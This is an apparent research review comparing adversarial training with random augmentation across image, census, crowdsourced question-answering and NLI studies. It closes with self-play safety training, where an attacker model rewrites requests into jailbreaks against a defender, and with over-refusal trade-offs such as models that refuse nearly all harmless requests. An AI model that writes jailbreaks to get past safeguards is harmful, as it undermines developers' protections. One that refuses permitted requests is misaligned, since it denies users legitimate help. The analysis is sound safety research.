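An adversary might still improve a good random method. AugMix, which mixes randomly chosen image operations, scored 86.6 per cent on CIFAR-10-C, and 88.3 per cent with the one-step adversary added. With a consistency penalty, AugMix scored 88.6 per cent without the adversary and 89.0 per cent with it, so the gain from the adversary fell from 1.7 points to 0.4. Yang and colleagues found the same kind of overlap between worst-case selection and a consistency penalty.

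The experiment lacks an arm that combines AugMix with Gaussian noise on half of each batch. Since noise alone matched the adversary on the corruptions other than noise, adding it to AugMix may well give the same 1.7 points. Calian and colleagues' comparison of AdA with AugMix leaves more doubt, because AdA used more than seven times as much compute.

On ImageNet-100, Kireev and colleagues found that adversarial noise training reached 57.7 per cent, 2.5 points more than half-batch Gaussian noise. However, they followed Rusak and colleagues in applying adversarial noise training to a pretrained network, while they trained the Gaussian noise network from random weights. Rusak and colleagues had found that Gaussian training also works better when it starts from a pretrained network. The 2.5-point difference therefore reflects both the adversary and a longer total training run.

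### Rotations and shifts

Rotating and shifting an image involves only three parameters, so a few random draws can search the space fairly well. Engstrom and colleagues attacked a classifier with these alterations in three ways, by following the gradient for 200 steps, trying random draws, and searching a grid. Grid search was much more effective than following the gradient. Because the loss rises and falls many times as an image turns or moves, a gradient search gets stuck at a local maximum. For pixel changes, however, gradient attacks reliably find changes close to the worst.

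Replacing random draws with gradient steps makes the search for harmful pixel changes far stronger, but it may weaken the search for harmful rotations and shifts. Engstrom and colleagues therefore trained against the worst of ten random rotations and shifts instead. In this setting the random search is the adversary, and the remaining question is whether training on the hardest copy works better than training on all of them.

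In their results so far, the hardest copy beat a single random copy by about 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet. On MNIST, random copies largely solved the problem. The researchers call the benefit of random augmentation relatively small, which fits ImageNet but hardly fits CIFAR-10, where it added 56 points.

Engstrom and colleagues say this method takes six times as long to train, but they may have estimated that figure rather than measured it. They explain it in a footnote by counting eleven passes per update instead of two, which is a factor of 5.5. If the true factor is closer to four, as the compute units suggest, a random-copies arm with the same compute would train on four random copies of each image instead of one.

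Compute can also be used at test time instead of in training. Engstrom and colleagues had a network classify several randomly altered versions of each test image and choose the most common answer. Their best ImageNet model reached 56 per cent accuracy against the strongest attack. Training on the worst of ten copies reached 52.76 per cent, so if the best model combined the two methods, voting added about three points. A comparison between a model that votes and one that classifies each image once needs to count the extra compute at test time.

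Yang and colleagues give a theoretical reason why random copies with a consistency penalty can replace an adversary. A classifier is invariant if it gives the same output for every permitted rotation and shift of an image. Its loss is then the same on every copy, so its average loss equals its worst-case loss. They prove that if the model can represent every invariant classifier, minimising the ordinary loss among invariant classifiers also minimises the worst-case loss. The penalty pushes the model towards invariance without searching for the worst copy.

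The proof assumes unlimited data and sets of altered images that do not overlap, and a penalty only approximates exact invariance. Still, the result fits the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, where training on random copies with the best penalty beat training on the worst of ten copies without a penalty. The theory also predicts that robustness to rotation need not reduce ordinary accuracy. On SVHN, whose house numbers already appear at various angles, robust training raised ordinary accuracy.

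Engstrom and colleagues found that robustness to pixel changes was largely independent of robustness to rotations, and that an attack combining the two did more damage than either alone. Training against an adversary can therefore make a model much more robust to that kind of attack without helping against another.

### Small changes to pixels

Attacks that can change every pixel by a small amount should favour the adversary most, because random copies almost never come close to the worst change. Rusak and colleagues ran such attacks on their corruption-trained ImageNet networks and on a network from Shafahi and colleagues' free adversarial training. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the attacks in the middle column limit the Euclidean length of the change to 0.12, and those in the last column change each pixel by at most 0.001.

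| Training | Clean images (%) | Attack limited in length (%) | Attack limited per pixel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 75.2 | 41.1 | 18.1 |
| Tuned Gaussian noise | 75.3 | 49.0 | 28.1 |
| Noise adversary | 75.7 | 50.1 | 28.6 |
| Free adversarial training | 60.5 | 58.1 | 58.5 |

The network given free adversarial training lost about two points of accuracy under either attack. The one trained with Gaussian noise lost 26 and 47 points, and the one trained against the noise adversary lost almost as many. Training against an adversary was not enough, because a generator that treats each pixel separately cannot produce the coordinated changes that the test attack uses. Extra compute probably does not explain the advantage of free training, which took about as long as ordinary training on CIFAR-10. But the networks differed in other ways, and the robustness from free training came with a 15-point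 loss of clean accuracy.

Gaussian noise did help a little, although theory might seem to suggest otherwise, probably because the noise was so much larger than the attack. Its total length was about 135, more than a thousand times the attack's limit of 0.12. Spread over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet image, noise of that length typically moves the image by about 0.35 in any one direction. That is nearly three times the attack's limit, even though almost none of the noise points in the damaging direction. The attack's per-pixel limit was also small, about a thirtieth of the usual 8 on the 0 to 255 scale.

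On MNIST, the same researchers found that Gaussian noise raised accuracy under a per-pixel attack from 55.8 to 73.6 per cent. Noise had almost no effect in Goodfellow and colleagues' earlier MNIST experiment, but there both the noise and the attack had a limit of 0.25, compared with an attack limit of 0.1 in the later experiment. The later experiment's large noise and small attack may account for much of the difference. The same combination may also explain some of the reported gains from random perturbations that theory has trouble explaining.

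### Frozen copies of census records

A more recent experiment, in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026), tests adaptation directly. Rivas and Frank studied adversarial training together with fairness between groups, and included a model trained on frozen adversarial copies as a control. Instead of images, they used Adult Income, a standard set of 45,222 census records, and predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

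The models were logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units. Each record has 102 inputs, but the attacker could change only six: age, years of education, weekly hours, capital gains, capital losses and a census weighting factor. The limit $\varepsilon$ on each change is measured in standard deviations of that input.

In the adaptive arm, Rivas and Frank attacked the current model with ten PGD steps at every update. In the frozen arm, they computed ten PGD copies of the data against an ordinary trained model and trained a new model on these copies and the clean data. They then ran a new attack on each finished model. The table gives the attack success rate, defined here as the share of initially correct predictions that the attack made incorrect.

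| Model | Training | ε = 0.1 (%) | ε = 0.2 (%) | ε = 0.3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Plain | 3.68 | 8.56 | 14.33 |
| | Frozen copies | 15.44 | 32.20 | 46.80 |
| | Adaptive | 0.77 | 1.59 | 2.37 |
| Neural network | Plain | 5.26 | 11.63 | 18.64 |
| | Frozen copies | 45.96 | 78.77 | 93.61 |
| | Adaptive | 0.84 | 1.86 | 3.30 |

For logistic regression at $\varepsilon=0.1$, the attack was 20 times as successful against the frozen arm as against the adaptive one. But the frozen arm also did four times worse than plain training, and almost nine times worse when the model was a neural network. If the frozen copies had merely been out of date, one would expect them to help less than adaptive ones, not to do this much harm.

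A likely reason is that the frozen copies reveal the label. The most damaging change against a logistic regression moves all the high earners in one direction and all the low earners in the opposite direction. A new model can learn to use the direction of the shift as a clue to the label, and an attacker who targets that model then only has to reverse the shift. An adaptive adversary prevents this because its next attack removes the clue as soon as the model starts to rely on it.

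The clean results fit this explanation. On unaltered records, logistic regression's balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on high and low earners, fell from 76.45 to 69.56 per cent. The neural network kept its clean accuracy, at 78.61 per cent, perhaps because it is flexible enough to treat shifted and unshifted records differently. Under the strongest attack its balanced accuracy was 4.45 per cent, far below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

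The experiment is therefore strong evidence against this frozen arm but weaker evidence about the value of adaptation in general. All the copies came from a single source model, and if the attacks had no random start, the ten copies of each record would be identical. Tramèr and colleagues computed their fixed examples on several networks, which makes it harder for the new model to learn any one pattern of shifts.

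Rivas and Frank kept no record of running times, so nobody can confirm that the two arms used the same compute, but a count of passes suggests that the adaptive arm did not use more. For each original record, the frozen arm trains on 11 records per epoch, which takes 33 units of compute. The adaptive arm makes ten attack steps and one update, which takes 23 units, or 33 if each attack step takes as much compute as an ordinary update. With equal numbers of epochs, the frozen arm therefore used at least as much compute, even without counting the work of making the copies, and made 11 times as many updates. Either run could have stopped early, which would change these totals.

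For logistic regression, the adaptive arm could also have produced the same training examples with less than a quarter of the compute by taking one attack step instead of ten. When a model is linear, the gradient always points in the same direction, so ten steps of 0.01 from the original record end in the same place as one step of 0.1.

Rivas and Frank ran each main arm three times with different random seeds but kept only the averages for the frozen arm, so they draw no paired conclusions from it. They also left out its fairness results, which had failed a consistency check between files. The adaptive arm's success rates all had standard deviations below one percentage point across seeds, so chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large. A mistake in the frozen arm's processing is harder to rule out, and a repeat of the experiment should keep the individual runs.

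### The number of dimensions

The image results fit reasonably well with the prediction that random copies can replace an adversary that has few choices in how to alter the input. The noise adversary altered 150,528 pixel values, but it treated every pixel the same way and the total size of its noise was fixed, so it could choose only how the noise values were distributed. Trying a few strengths of Gaussian noise covers much of that choice, and the random arm nearly matched the adversary. In free adversarial training, the adversary could choose each pixel's change separately, and the random arm fell far behind.

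Corruption benchmarks are a weaker test of the prediction, since nobody searches for the worst corruption of each image. Kireev and colleagues' adversary could also change each pixel separately, yet training with Gaussian noise did as well as adversarial training on blur, weather and digital corruptions. The theory concerns how well training on randomly altered copies prepares a model for a worst-case attack, so it doesn't imply that worst-case training has any advantage on corruptions that no attacker chose.

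Rotations on ImageNet are the clearest difficulty. With only three parameters, training on random copies should have come close to training on the worst of ten copies, but it trailed by almost 20 points. In theory, learning from random copies can be slow, and the random-copy training used only about a quarter of the compute, so the gap might close with equal budgets.

The census experiment has only six dimensions, so random copies have a good chance of coming close to the worst change. The permitted changes form a six-dimensional box with 64 corners, and for a linear model the worst change is always at a corner. If the six inputs matter equally, the best of 21 randomly chosen corners achieves on average about 73 per cent of the adversary's effect. Frozen copies from one linear model put each record at only one corner, so they cover little of the box. Rivas and Frank did not include a random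 arm. Training on ten random corners per record would show how much of the adaptive arm's success comes from tracking the model and how much from covering more of the box.

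## Randomised studies with human adversaries

In the experiments on images and census records, the adversary was a program, and researchers could measure its compute in passes through a network. In adversarial data collection, the adversaries are people. They write examples meant to fool a model, and researchers train that model or another one on the examples. This method is most common for language tasks, where a program that rewrites a text freely may change the correct answer. With human adversaries, the budget consists mainly of examples, working time and pay.

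With human adversaries, unlike programs, the results can depend on who takes part. Workers differ in skill and care, and those who sign up to fool a model might write better questions than other people even with no model present. Randomly assigning workers to groups makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in the data comes from the task rather than from who did it.

### Questions written to fool BERT

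Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, recruited 984 crowdworkers, 741 of whom wrote questions. The researchers randomly assigned the writers to fool BERT, to fool ELECTRA, or to write with no model present. They had trained both language models on 23,100 existing questions. Each writer read the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, wrote five questions about the passage and highlighted the answers. The three groups worked from the same 10,000 passages and wrote about 50,000 questions each.

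Kaushik and colleagues used only part of this material. They took the passages on which at least one question had fooled BERT and counted the fooling questions on each. If a passage had three, it supplied three questions to each of three training sets:

- the fooling set got the three questions that had fooled BERT
- the unfiltered set got three of the five questions written to fool BERT, chosen at random whether or not they had succeeded
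- the standard set got three of the five questions written with no model present, also chosen at random.

Each set had about 11,300 training questions, with the same number per passage. The researchers built three more sets from the ELECTRA group in the same way, with about 14,600 questions each.

They then trained several models ten times on each set. The table shows the results for RoBERTa, a third language model, on the BERT sets. The scores are exact-match percentages, the share of questions for which the model picks out exactly the right words. Earlier researchers built the first three tests by asking people to fool RoBERTa, BERT and an older model, BiDAF. The last column averages the published scores on 12 other question-answering datasets.

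| Training set | Test built against RoBERTa | Test built against BERT | Test built against BiDAF | 12 other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.8 | 20.0 | 40.0 | 43.9 |
| Fooling | 21.9 | 30.2 | 46.3 | 38.0 |
| Unfiltered | 21.3 | 31.3 | 48.0 | 42.6 |

Kaushik and colleagues report that training on the fooling set gave gains of 9.1, 9.3 and 6.2 points on the three adversarial tests, but the scores in their table imply 10.2 for the second. On the other datasets, models trained on the fooling set did worse than those trained on the standard set in 11 of 12 cases. The exception was DROP, whose makers also collected it adversarially.

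The gains depended on which model the researchers trained. When they trained BERT itself, the fooling set led to scores 1.9 and 0.6 points higher than the standard set on the first two adversarial tests, but 5.0 points lower on the third. The standard set led to significantly better scores on 9 of the 12 other datasets, often by more than ten points.

This may be partly because writers learned what BERT was good at and avoided it. Among the held-out questions, 148 standard ones began with "when", compared with 50 fooling ones. Training on the fooling set therefore includes few questions about dates, which are common in ordinary use.

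Mixing the new questions with the 23,100 original ones did not solve the problem. RoBERTa trained on the original questions alone averaged 46.6 per cent on the 12 datasets. Adding the standard set raised this to 47.7 and adding the unfiltered set to 47.0, but adding the fooling set lowered it to 42.2.

### Trying to fool a model and succeeding

Few experiments include anything like the unfiltered set, which separates the effect of asking people to fool a model from the effect of keeping only the questions that fooled it. A random-copies arm similarly separates the effect of making altered copies from the effect of selecting the hardest ones.

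Training on the unfiltered set raised scores on the adversarial tests about as much as training on the fooling set, and it lowered scores on the other datasets by 1.3 points instead of 5.9. Selecting the successful questions therefore brought no extra gain and caused most of the loss on the other datasets. The comparison probably understates the effect of selection because the two sets overlap. On the passages in the training set, an average of 3.3 questions out of five fooled BERT, so about two-thirds of the unfiltered questions must have fooled it too.

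Selecting questions that fool a model may do harm because it also selects mistakes. If a writer highlights the wrong answer, a model that answers correctly counts as fooled. The researchers had other workers check only about a fifth of the questions, and they discarded a writer's work if at least 20 per cent of the checked questions were faulty. Some poor questions remained, including one in the fooling set that combines two questions: "What is Lothal and its ancient location?"

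Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, prove that if people keep collecting a model's errors and adding them to the training data, examples with random labels come to make up a substantial fraction of the data, however rare they were at first. The proof assumes that the share of all examples with random labels is larger than the error rate a model can reach.

### Equal numbers of questions, unequal pay

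Kaushik and colleagues matched the number of questions, the passages and the base pay, which was $0.75 for five questions. But writers in the adversarial groups earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled the model, which doubled their pay if they fooled it every time. The bonus was necessary to make people try to fool the model, but it also gave them a reason to work harder in general that the standard writers didn't have. A fourth group, with no model but a bonus for questions that other people judged difficult, would have separated the effect of the model from the effect of the bonus.

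The choice of passages also depended on the adversary, because all three BERT sets use only passages on which someone had fooled BERT. This keeps the comparison between the sets fair, but someone collecting standard questions would have had no reason to throw away the other passages, so their data would have been more varied.

The bonuses add more to the cost than the amount per question suggests. Each group's base pay is about $7,500 at $0.75 per passage, and the 13,590 fooling questions in the BERT training, validation and test sets add at least $2,000 in bonuses.

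| Questions kept | Writers' pay | Number of questions | Pay per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, all | $7,500 | 50,000 | $0.15 |
| Adversarial, all | $9,500 | 50,000 | $0.19 |
| Adversarial, fooling only | $9,500 | 13,590 | $0.70 |

These are rough estimates that leave out checking, pilot studies and fees (the whole project cost about $50,000), but the money paid for the fooling questions would have bought nearly five times as many standard ones. Researchers still commonly match datasets by number of examples rather than by cost. *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (2022) describes a competition in which one task was to submit 10,000 training examples, regardless of what each cost to write.

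Matching by pay would make the fooling set look even worse on the 12 other datasets, where it lost despite costing more. It would probably also shrink the fooling set's gains on the adversarial tests. When Kaushik and colleagues added the 23,100 original questions to the standard set, tripling its size, RoBERTa's scores on those tests rose by 3.3, 6.6 and 3.4 points, between a third and two-thirds of the fooling set's advantage. The original questions came from a different source, so these increases are only weak evidence of what more standard questions would have done.

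### Twenty rounds against a changing model

BERT and ELECTRA did not change while people were trying to fool them, so that experiment says nothing about adaptation. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, tested it directly. Their task was natural language inference, in which a model reads a passage and decides whether a further sentence, the hypothesis, definitely follows from it. They collected hypotheses in three ways, for 20 rounds each:

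- with no model
- with a static model, which stayed the same in every round
- with a dynamic model, which the researchers retrained after each round on everything collected so far.

The static condition is a frozen-adversary arm, and the dynamic condition is an adaptive arm. Both started from the same RoBERTa model, and both showed writers the model's prediction after each hypothesis and paid them a bonus if they fooled the model and other workers confirmed the label.

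Each condition produced 550 hypotheses per round, or 11,000 in total. At least three other workers labelled every hypothesis, and the researchers dropped those on which people disagreed. This left 7,684 hypotheses in the no-model condition, 7,102 in the static-model condition and 6,911 in the dynamic-model condition, which therefore had 10 per cent less data than the no-model condition. The researchers kept hypotheses that had failed to fool the model, as in Kaushik and colleagues' unfiltered set.

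For the test, eight researchers wrote 1,000 examples about the same passages without using a model. RoBERTa scored 84.4 per cent after training on the dynamic data, compared with 93.2 per cent for people. It made 26 per cent fewer errors than after training on the standard data, which implies a standard score of about 79 per cent. Training on the static data gave a score between the dynamic and standard scores, and all three differences were statistically significant.

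For the first four rounds, the standard data gave the best accuracy, so an experiment that stopped there would have made adversarial collection look worse. Accuracy then levelled off with the standard data but kept improving with the dynamic data. Only the hypotheses written against the dynamic model grew more complex from round to round.

Examples written against one model might help only that model, so Wallace and colleagues also trained a newer one, ALBERT, on the final data. It scored 83.1 per cent with the standard data, 84.6 with the static data and 85.8 with the dynamic data. Having a model to fool therefore added 1.5 points, and updating that model added another 1.2. The total gain of 2.7 points is about half of RoBERTa's, so some of the benefit seems specific to the model that people were attacking.

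Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as a standard one, because people took longer to write and check it. An equal-cost comparison would use about ten rounds of dynamic data and 20 rounds of standard data. Wallace and colleagues judge from their learning curves that the dynamic data would still give better results, because adding standard data had stopped helping much by then.

All the hypotheses behind this result concern just ten paragraphs, with about 700 training examples for each, and the test uses the same ten. On two tests with other texts, the three final models did about equally well, and no better than the model they had started from. The researchers chose a domain small enough for 20 rounds to cover, as a stand-in for years of collection on a larger one, but nobody has shown that the result holds at the larger scale.

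The paper also does not describe randomly assigning workers to conditions. Wallace and colleagues ran the conditions in parallel at the same time of day and barred workers from joining more than one. This rules out some differences between the groups, but workers may still have chosen the condition they preferred. With only 104 to 121 workers per condition, a few unusually good writers could affect the results.

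Further rounds might not have helped. Shirali and colleagues study an idealised version of the process, in which people find all of the current model's errors and the next model trains on a mixture of the original data and every earlier batch of errors. The final answer is a majority vote of all the models. If each model can reach an error of $\varepsilon$ on its own training data, three rounds reduce the final error to the order of $\varepsilon^2$, but in the worst case more rounds don't reduce it further. Each old batch becomes a smaller part of the mixture, so a new model can repeat old mistakes with little increase in its overall error.

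The researchers checked this by simulation on CIFAR-10 and on a set of language-inference examples, giving more weight to the examples that earlier models got wrong. The error levelled off above zero in both. But a process that stalls at an error of $\varepsilon^2$ still does better than the $\varepsilon$ guaranteed without it, so the theory is compatible with an advantage for dynamic data. It is mainly a reason not to expect that advantage to keep growing.

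### A later randomised study

*Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) again used questions about Wikipedia passages, and randomly assigned 1,931 workers to 20 ways of writing them. Each way produced 2,000 training questions. All workers received the same base pay, and those working with a model earned a bonus for fooling it. Three other workers checked every question, and the researchers kept valid questions whether or not they had fooled the model.

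Two of the 20 settings repeat the basic comparison. The scores here are F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words.

| | No model | Model to fool |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per question (seconds) | 57.2 | 61.5 |
| Valid questions that the model got wrong (%) | 0.63 | 1.86 |
| Test built against RoBERTa | 21.1 | 26.9 |
| Test built against BERT | 28.3 | 34.2 |
| Test built against BiDAF | 43.5 | 53.0 |
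| 12 other datasets | 52.0 | 58.8 |

The adversarial questions were better on all 12 datasets in the collection where Kaushik and colleagues had found them worse, though on one dataset the lead was only 0.1 points. The average lead is 6.8 points, but SearchQA and DROP account for over 40 per cent of the total lead, and without them the average is 4.7 points.

The budgets were also closer. Adversarial questions took 7.5 per cent longer to write, and about 150 more standard questions could have been written in the extra time. So few adversarial questions fooled the model that bonuses can have added little to the cost. Another 150 standard questions would probably not have closed the gap.

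Bartolo and colleagues report one score per setting, so a difference between two settings could be due to chance. The other 18 settings, in which a second model suggested questions that the workers could accept, edit or ignore, make that less likely. Across all 20 settings, average scores on the 12 datasets ranged from 54.5 to 58.8 in the 16 settings where workers had a model to fool, and from 52.0 to 54.3 in the four where they did not.

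One of those four shows that hard questions alone are not enough. The second model suggested the questions that the question-answering model was worst at, but the workers had no model to fool. The question-answering model got 4.02 per cent of the questions wrong, more than twice the share in the basic adversarial setting, yet the average score on the 12 datasets was only 54.3. Only about 37 of the 2,000 basic adversarial questions fooled the model, so the gain in that setting must have come mostly from questions that did not fool it. Both results fit Kaushik and colleagues' finding that trying to fool the model matters more than succeeding.

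Suggestions can also make adversarial writing faster than standard writing. When a model suggested both the question and the answer, workers in one adversarial setting needed a median of 38.5 seconds per question, a third less than standard writers working alone, and the resulting data scored 55.9. In *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024) tried several kinds of help for people writing German examples to fool a hate-speech detector, and found that a mixture worked best.

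### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from whether a study kept questions that failed to fool the model. The fooling set, which excluded them, did badly outside adversarial tests, while Wallace and colleagues and Bartolo and colleagues kept them and got better results. But the unfiltered set also kept them and still did slightly worse than standard data on the 12 datasets, so something else must have contributed to the difference between that small loss and the clear gain found elsewhere.

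Differences in checking are a likely explanation for the studies' different results. The two later studies had at least three people check every example, while Kaushik and colleagues checked about a fifth. Wrong answers probably do more harm in adversarial data, where writers have a reason to submit anything that fools the model. Kaushik and colleagues published their data, so someone could test this explanation without collecting more, by rechecking the questions and training on the valid ones.

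The model's strength may also matter. People fooled Kaushik and colleagues' BERT with at least a quarter of their questions, perhaps by finding a weakness and using it repeatedly. Bartolo and colleagues' model was far harder to fool, so their writers may have had to try many kinds of question. The evidence is indirect, because neither group varied the model's strength while keeping the rest of the procedure fixed.

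Studies disagree about how the amount of data affects the benefit of adversarial data. Bartolo and colleagues, whose own sets were less than a fifth the size of Kaushik and colleagues', suggest that adversarial questions help most when data is scarce. Wallace and colleagues found the opposite, with standard data giving better results for the first 2,200 hypotheses. The tasks and the models' earlier training differed, so both could be right about their own setting.

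The results of all three studies depend on the choice of test. A gain on tests that people wrote to fool a model may come partly from training and test questions being similar in style. The difficulty of these tests also depends on which model people were trying to fool. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports that stronger models lead people to write harder test examples.

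### Matching the effort of attackers

Random assignment can also make the final test fairer. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to detect when a sentence added to a story describes an injury to a character. They improved it with examples that contractors wrote to fool it and with automatic paraphrases of those examples. To compare the versions, they randomly assigned each contractor one version to attack each day, without saying which, so that every version faced about the same effort.

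After adversarial training, the average time contractors needed to fool the classifier rose from 13 to 26 minutes with a tool that suggested word changes, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. Performance on ordinary text did not get worse. The researchers trained every version on 166,210 examples, removing an ordinary example for each adversarial one they added, so the improvement can't be due to a larger dataset.

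The labour did not match, however, because contractors had to write many of the adversarial examples by hand, while a language model produced the ordinary ones and people only labelled them. The adversarial examples also contained injuries more often, so swapping them in raised the number of injuries in the training data by about a quarter. A control that added ordinary examples of injuries instead would have shown whether the extra injuries alone made the classifier harder to fool.

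In robotics, too, datasets of similar size can require different amounts of labour. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Data Collection*, had one person steer a robot arm while another moved the objects and changed the instructions. A robot trained on a fifth of this data succeeded in 65 per cent of trials, while one trained on all the ordinary demonstrations succeeded in 24 per cent. The full datasets had similar numbers of frames (96,000 and 90,000) and took about the same time per frame to collect. But the adversarial method needs two people, so if both work throughout, it takes about 1.8 times as many person-hours.

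Huang and colleagues did not assign operators at random, and they varied the height of the table only in the adversarial condition. In the ordinary demonstrations, the objects also stayed near the middle of the table, and the robot trained on those demonstrations failed every time the objects were elsewhere. Placing the objects at random before each ordinary demonstration might produce much of the same gain without a second person.

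## Language models trained against attackers

Human attackers are expensive, which limits the number of rounds of attack and retraining. A language model can write attacks for little more than the price of generating the text, and it can change its approach as its target changes. Several groups now use language models as attackers to train other language models to resist jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its developers want it to refuse. A prompt injection is text with instructions that conflict with those of the user or developer, often placed in a web page or email that the model reads during a task.

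The attacker uses its own compute and makes the defender's training prompts more varied, so a gain in robustness may again have causes other than adaptation.

### How self-play training works

Each round starts from a seed prompt, a plain request that is either harmful or harmless. The attacker model rewrites the seed to make it harder to handle, and the defender model answers the rewritten prompt. A third model, the judge, then decides whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused. The defender earns a reward for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The attacker earns a reward when the defender does the opposite. Reinforcement learning then updates both, making outputs with above-average rewards more likely. If $y_A$ is the attacker's prompt, $y_D$ the defender's answer and $r$ the defender's reward, the two models $\pi_A$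 and $\pi_D$ play the game

$$\min_{\pi_A}\,\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(y_A,y_D)\big].$$

This resembles the objective of adversarial training on images, but the search is over texts instead of pixel changes. The harmless seeds matter because a defender trained only on harmful requests could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove that, in an idealised version of the game, the defender answers every prompt safely if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone. The proof assumes that an unsafe answer earns the defender −1 and any safe answer, including a refusal, earns at least zero. If some prompt still drew an unsafe answer, the attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's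 reward to −1. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, so the two would not be at an equilibrium.

The proof describes the end point of training but does not show that training reaches it. A defender that refuses every request would also be safe against every prompt. The guarantee therefore gives no reason to expect an adaptive attacker to produce a better model than a frozen attacker on the same budget, and whether it does must be tested by experiment.

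### Self-RedTeam and its control

In Liu and colleagues' method, Self-RedTeam, a single model plays both attacker and defender. It switches roles according to its instructions and writes out private reasoning before each prompt or answer. The seeds are 26,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a large set of artificial requests for safety training, half of them harmful. In a defender-only arm, the model trains by the same reinforcement learning but never plays the attacker.

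Training with private reasoning made the models worse at ordinary conversation. For the openly available 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the win rate on a test of general instructions fell from 36.9 per cent to about 22 per cent in both arms. Liu and colleagues therefore added a second version of each arm that included supervised training on 30,000 of the original model's answers to ordinary prompts. This raised the win rate to 35.5 per cent for the defender-only arm and 38.1 per cent for self-play.

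The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, on harmful WildJailbreak prompts already rewritten as jailbreaks. The model in the last row started with its safety training removed.

| Model | Before training | Defender-only | Self-play | Defender-only, with supervised training | Self-play, with supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6 | 68.1 | 51.0 | 65.5 | 53.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 | 59.4 | 31.8 | 56.6 | 48.9 |
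| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2 | 51.4 | 27.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 34.5 | 14.0 | 25.9 | 21.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety removed | 99.1 | 69.5 | 53.6 | 43.2 | 24.0 |

Self-play gave the lower rate in every pair. The defender-only arm achieved between about half and two-thirds of self-play's reduction without supervised training, and between 64 and 90 per cent with it. The value of the adversary depends on what else the training includes, as with worst-case selection and the consistency penalty on rotated images.

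The advantage also depends heavily on the test. Averaged over the four models that kept their original safety training, self-play with supervised training beat the matching defender-only arm by 9.3 points on WildJailbreak and 3.2 points on the jailbreaks in WildGuardTest. On HarmBench, which includes stored attacks from 15 methods, self-play led by 0.7 points. On DAN, a set of jailbreaks that circulated online, it was half a point behind, and the two arms were nearly level on each of the four models (10.4 and 10.6 per cent on Qwen2.5-14B, for example).

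One explanation is that WildJailbreak resembles what the self-play defender practised. The benchmark's prompts are rewritten versions of plain requests, and the attacker was trained to rewrite plain requests from the same collection. Self-play may have taught the defender to handle such rewrites without making it much harder to fool in other ways. The results without supervised training count against this explanation, because self-play's advantage was wider there. It led on HarmBench for all four models and on DAN for the three Qwen models, though it trailed by 4.9 points on DAN for Llama.

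Part of the gain on Llama came from refusing more prompts. Without supervised training, the self-play version answered 85.2 per cent of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, compared with 95.2 per cent for the defender-only version. A low attack success rate means little without the rate at which the model answers harmless prompts. Liu and colleagues also tested a rival method that cut Llama's attack success rate on WildJailbreak to 13.8 per cent, but the resulting model answered only 0.4 per cent of the harmless requests in another test.

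### Fifty per cent more samples

Self-play took 2 hours 43 minutes on Llama, compared with 1 hour 51 minutes for defender-only training. Liu and colleagues report that self-play took 44 to 48 per cent longer across two models, and they attribute the extra time to a 50 per cent increase in training samples.

The increase probably consists of the attacker's turns. In self-play, the attacker rewrites half of the seeds and the defender gets the other half unchanged. The defender answers one prompt per seed either way, and each rewritten prompt is also a training sample for the attacker, so the model learns from $1+\tfrac12=1.5$ samples per seed. If this explains the increase, the defender trained on no more prompts than in the defender-only arm. But the two roles share all their weights, and learning to write jailbreaks may help a model recognise them.

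With supervised training, the self-play run on Llama took 3 hours 33 minutes and the defender-only run took 3 hours 35 minutes. This apparent compute match may be accidental. Supervised training added 50 minutes to the self-play run and 105 minutes to the defender-only run, although both used the same kind of auxiliary data, and Liu and colleagues do not explain the difference. On Qwen2.5-7B, self-play with supervised training still took 15 per cent longer.

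More compute would probably not have helped the defender-only arm much. It soon reached an almost perfect harmlessness score on its own training prompts, and reinforcement learning yields little further improvement once nearly every answer earns the same reward. In the 20-round study with human adversaries, accuracy on ordinary data also levelled off. A run 50 per cent longer would have been an easy way to check this, but the difference in prompts seems a likelier explanation than training time.

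### The arm that is missing

The main text describes the defender-only arm as training against a static attacker, but according to the data appendix, that arm had no attacker and the model saw only the original seeds. The adaptive arm is therefore compared directly with an arm that has no attacker, and it differs from that arm in four ways: the defender sees rewritten prompts, the prompts are harder, the attacker adapts as the defender changes, and the model also trains in the attacking role.

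The missing arm would use the same number of rewritten prompts, but from a frozen attacker. Before training, the original model could rewrite half of the harmful and half of the harmless seeds, with the same instructions as in self-play and the same check that each rewritten prompt keeps its meaning. The defender would then train on that fixed set. If it did as well as the self-play model, the benefit would come from rewriting, which is a form of augmentation, and the adaptive attacker would be unnecessary. Using a separate copy of the model as the attacker would show whether sharing weights matters.

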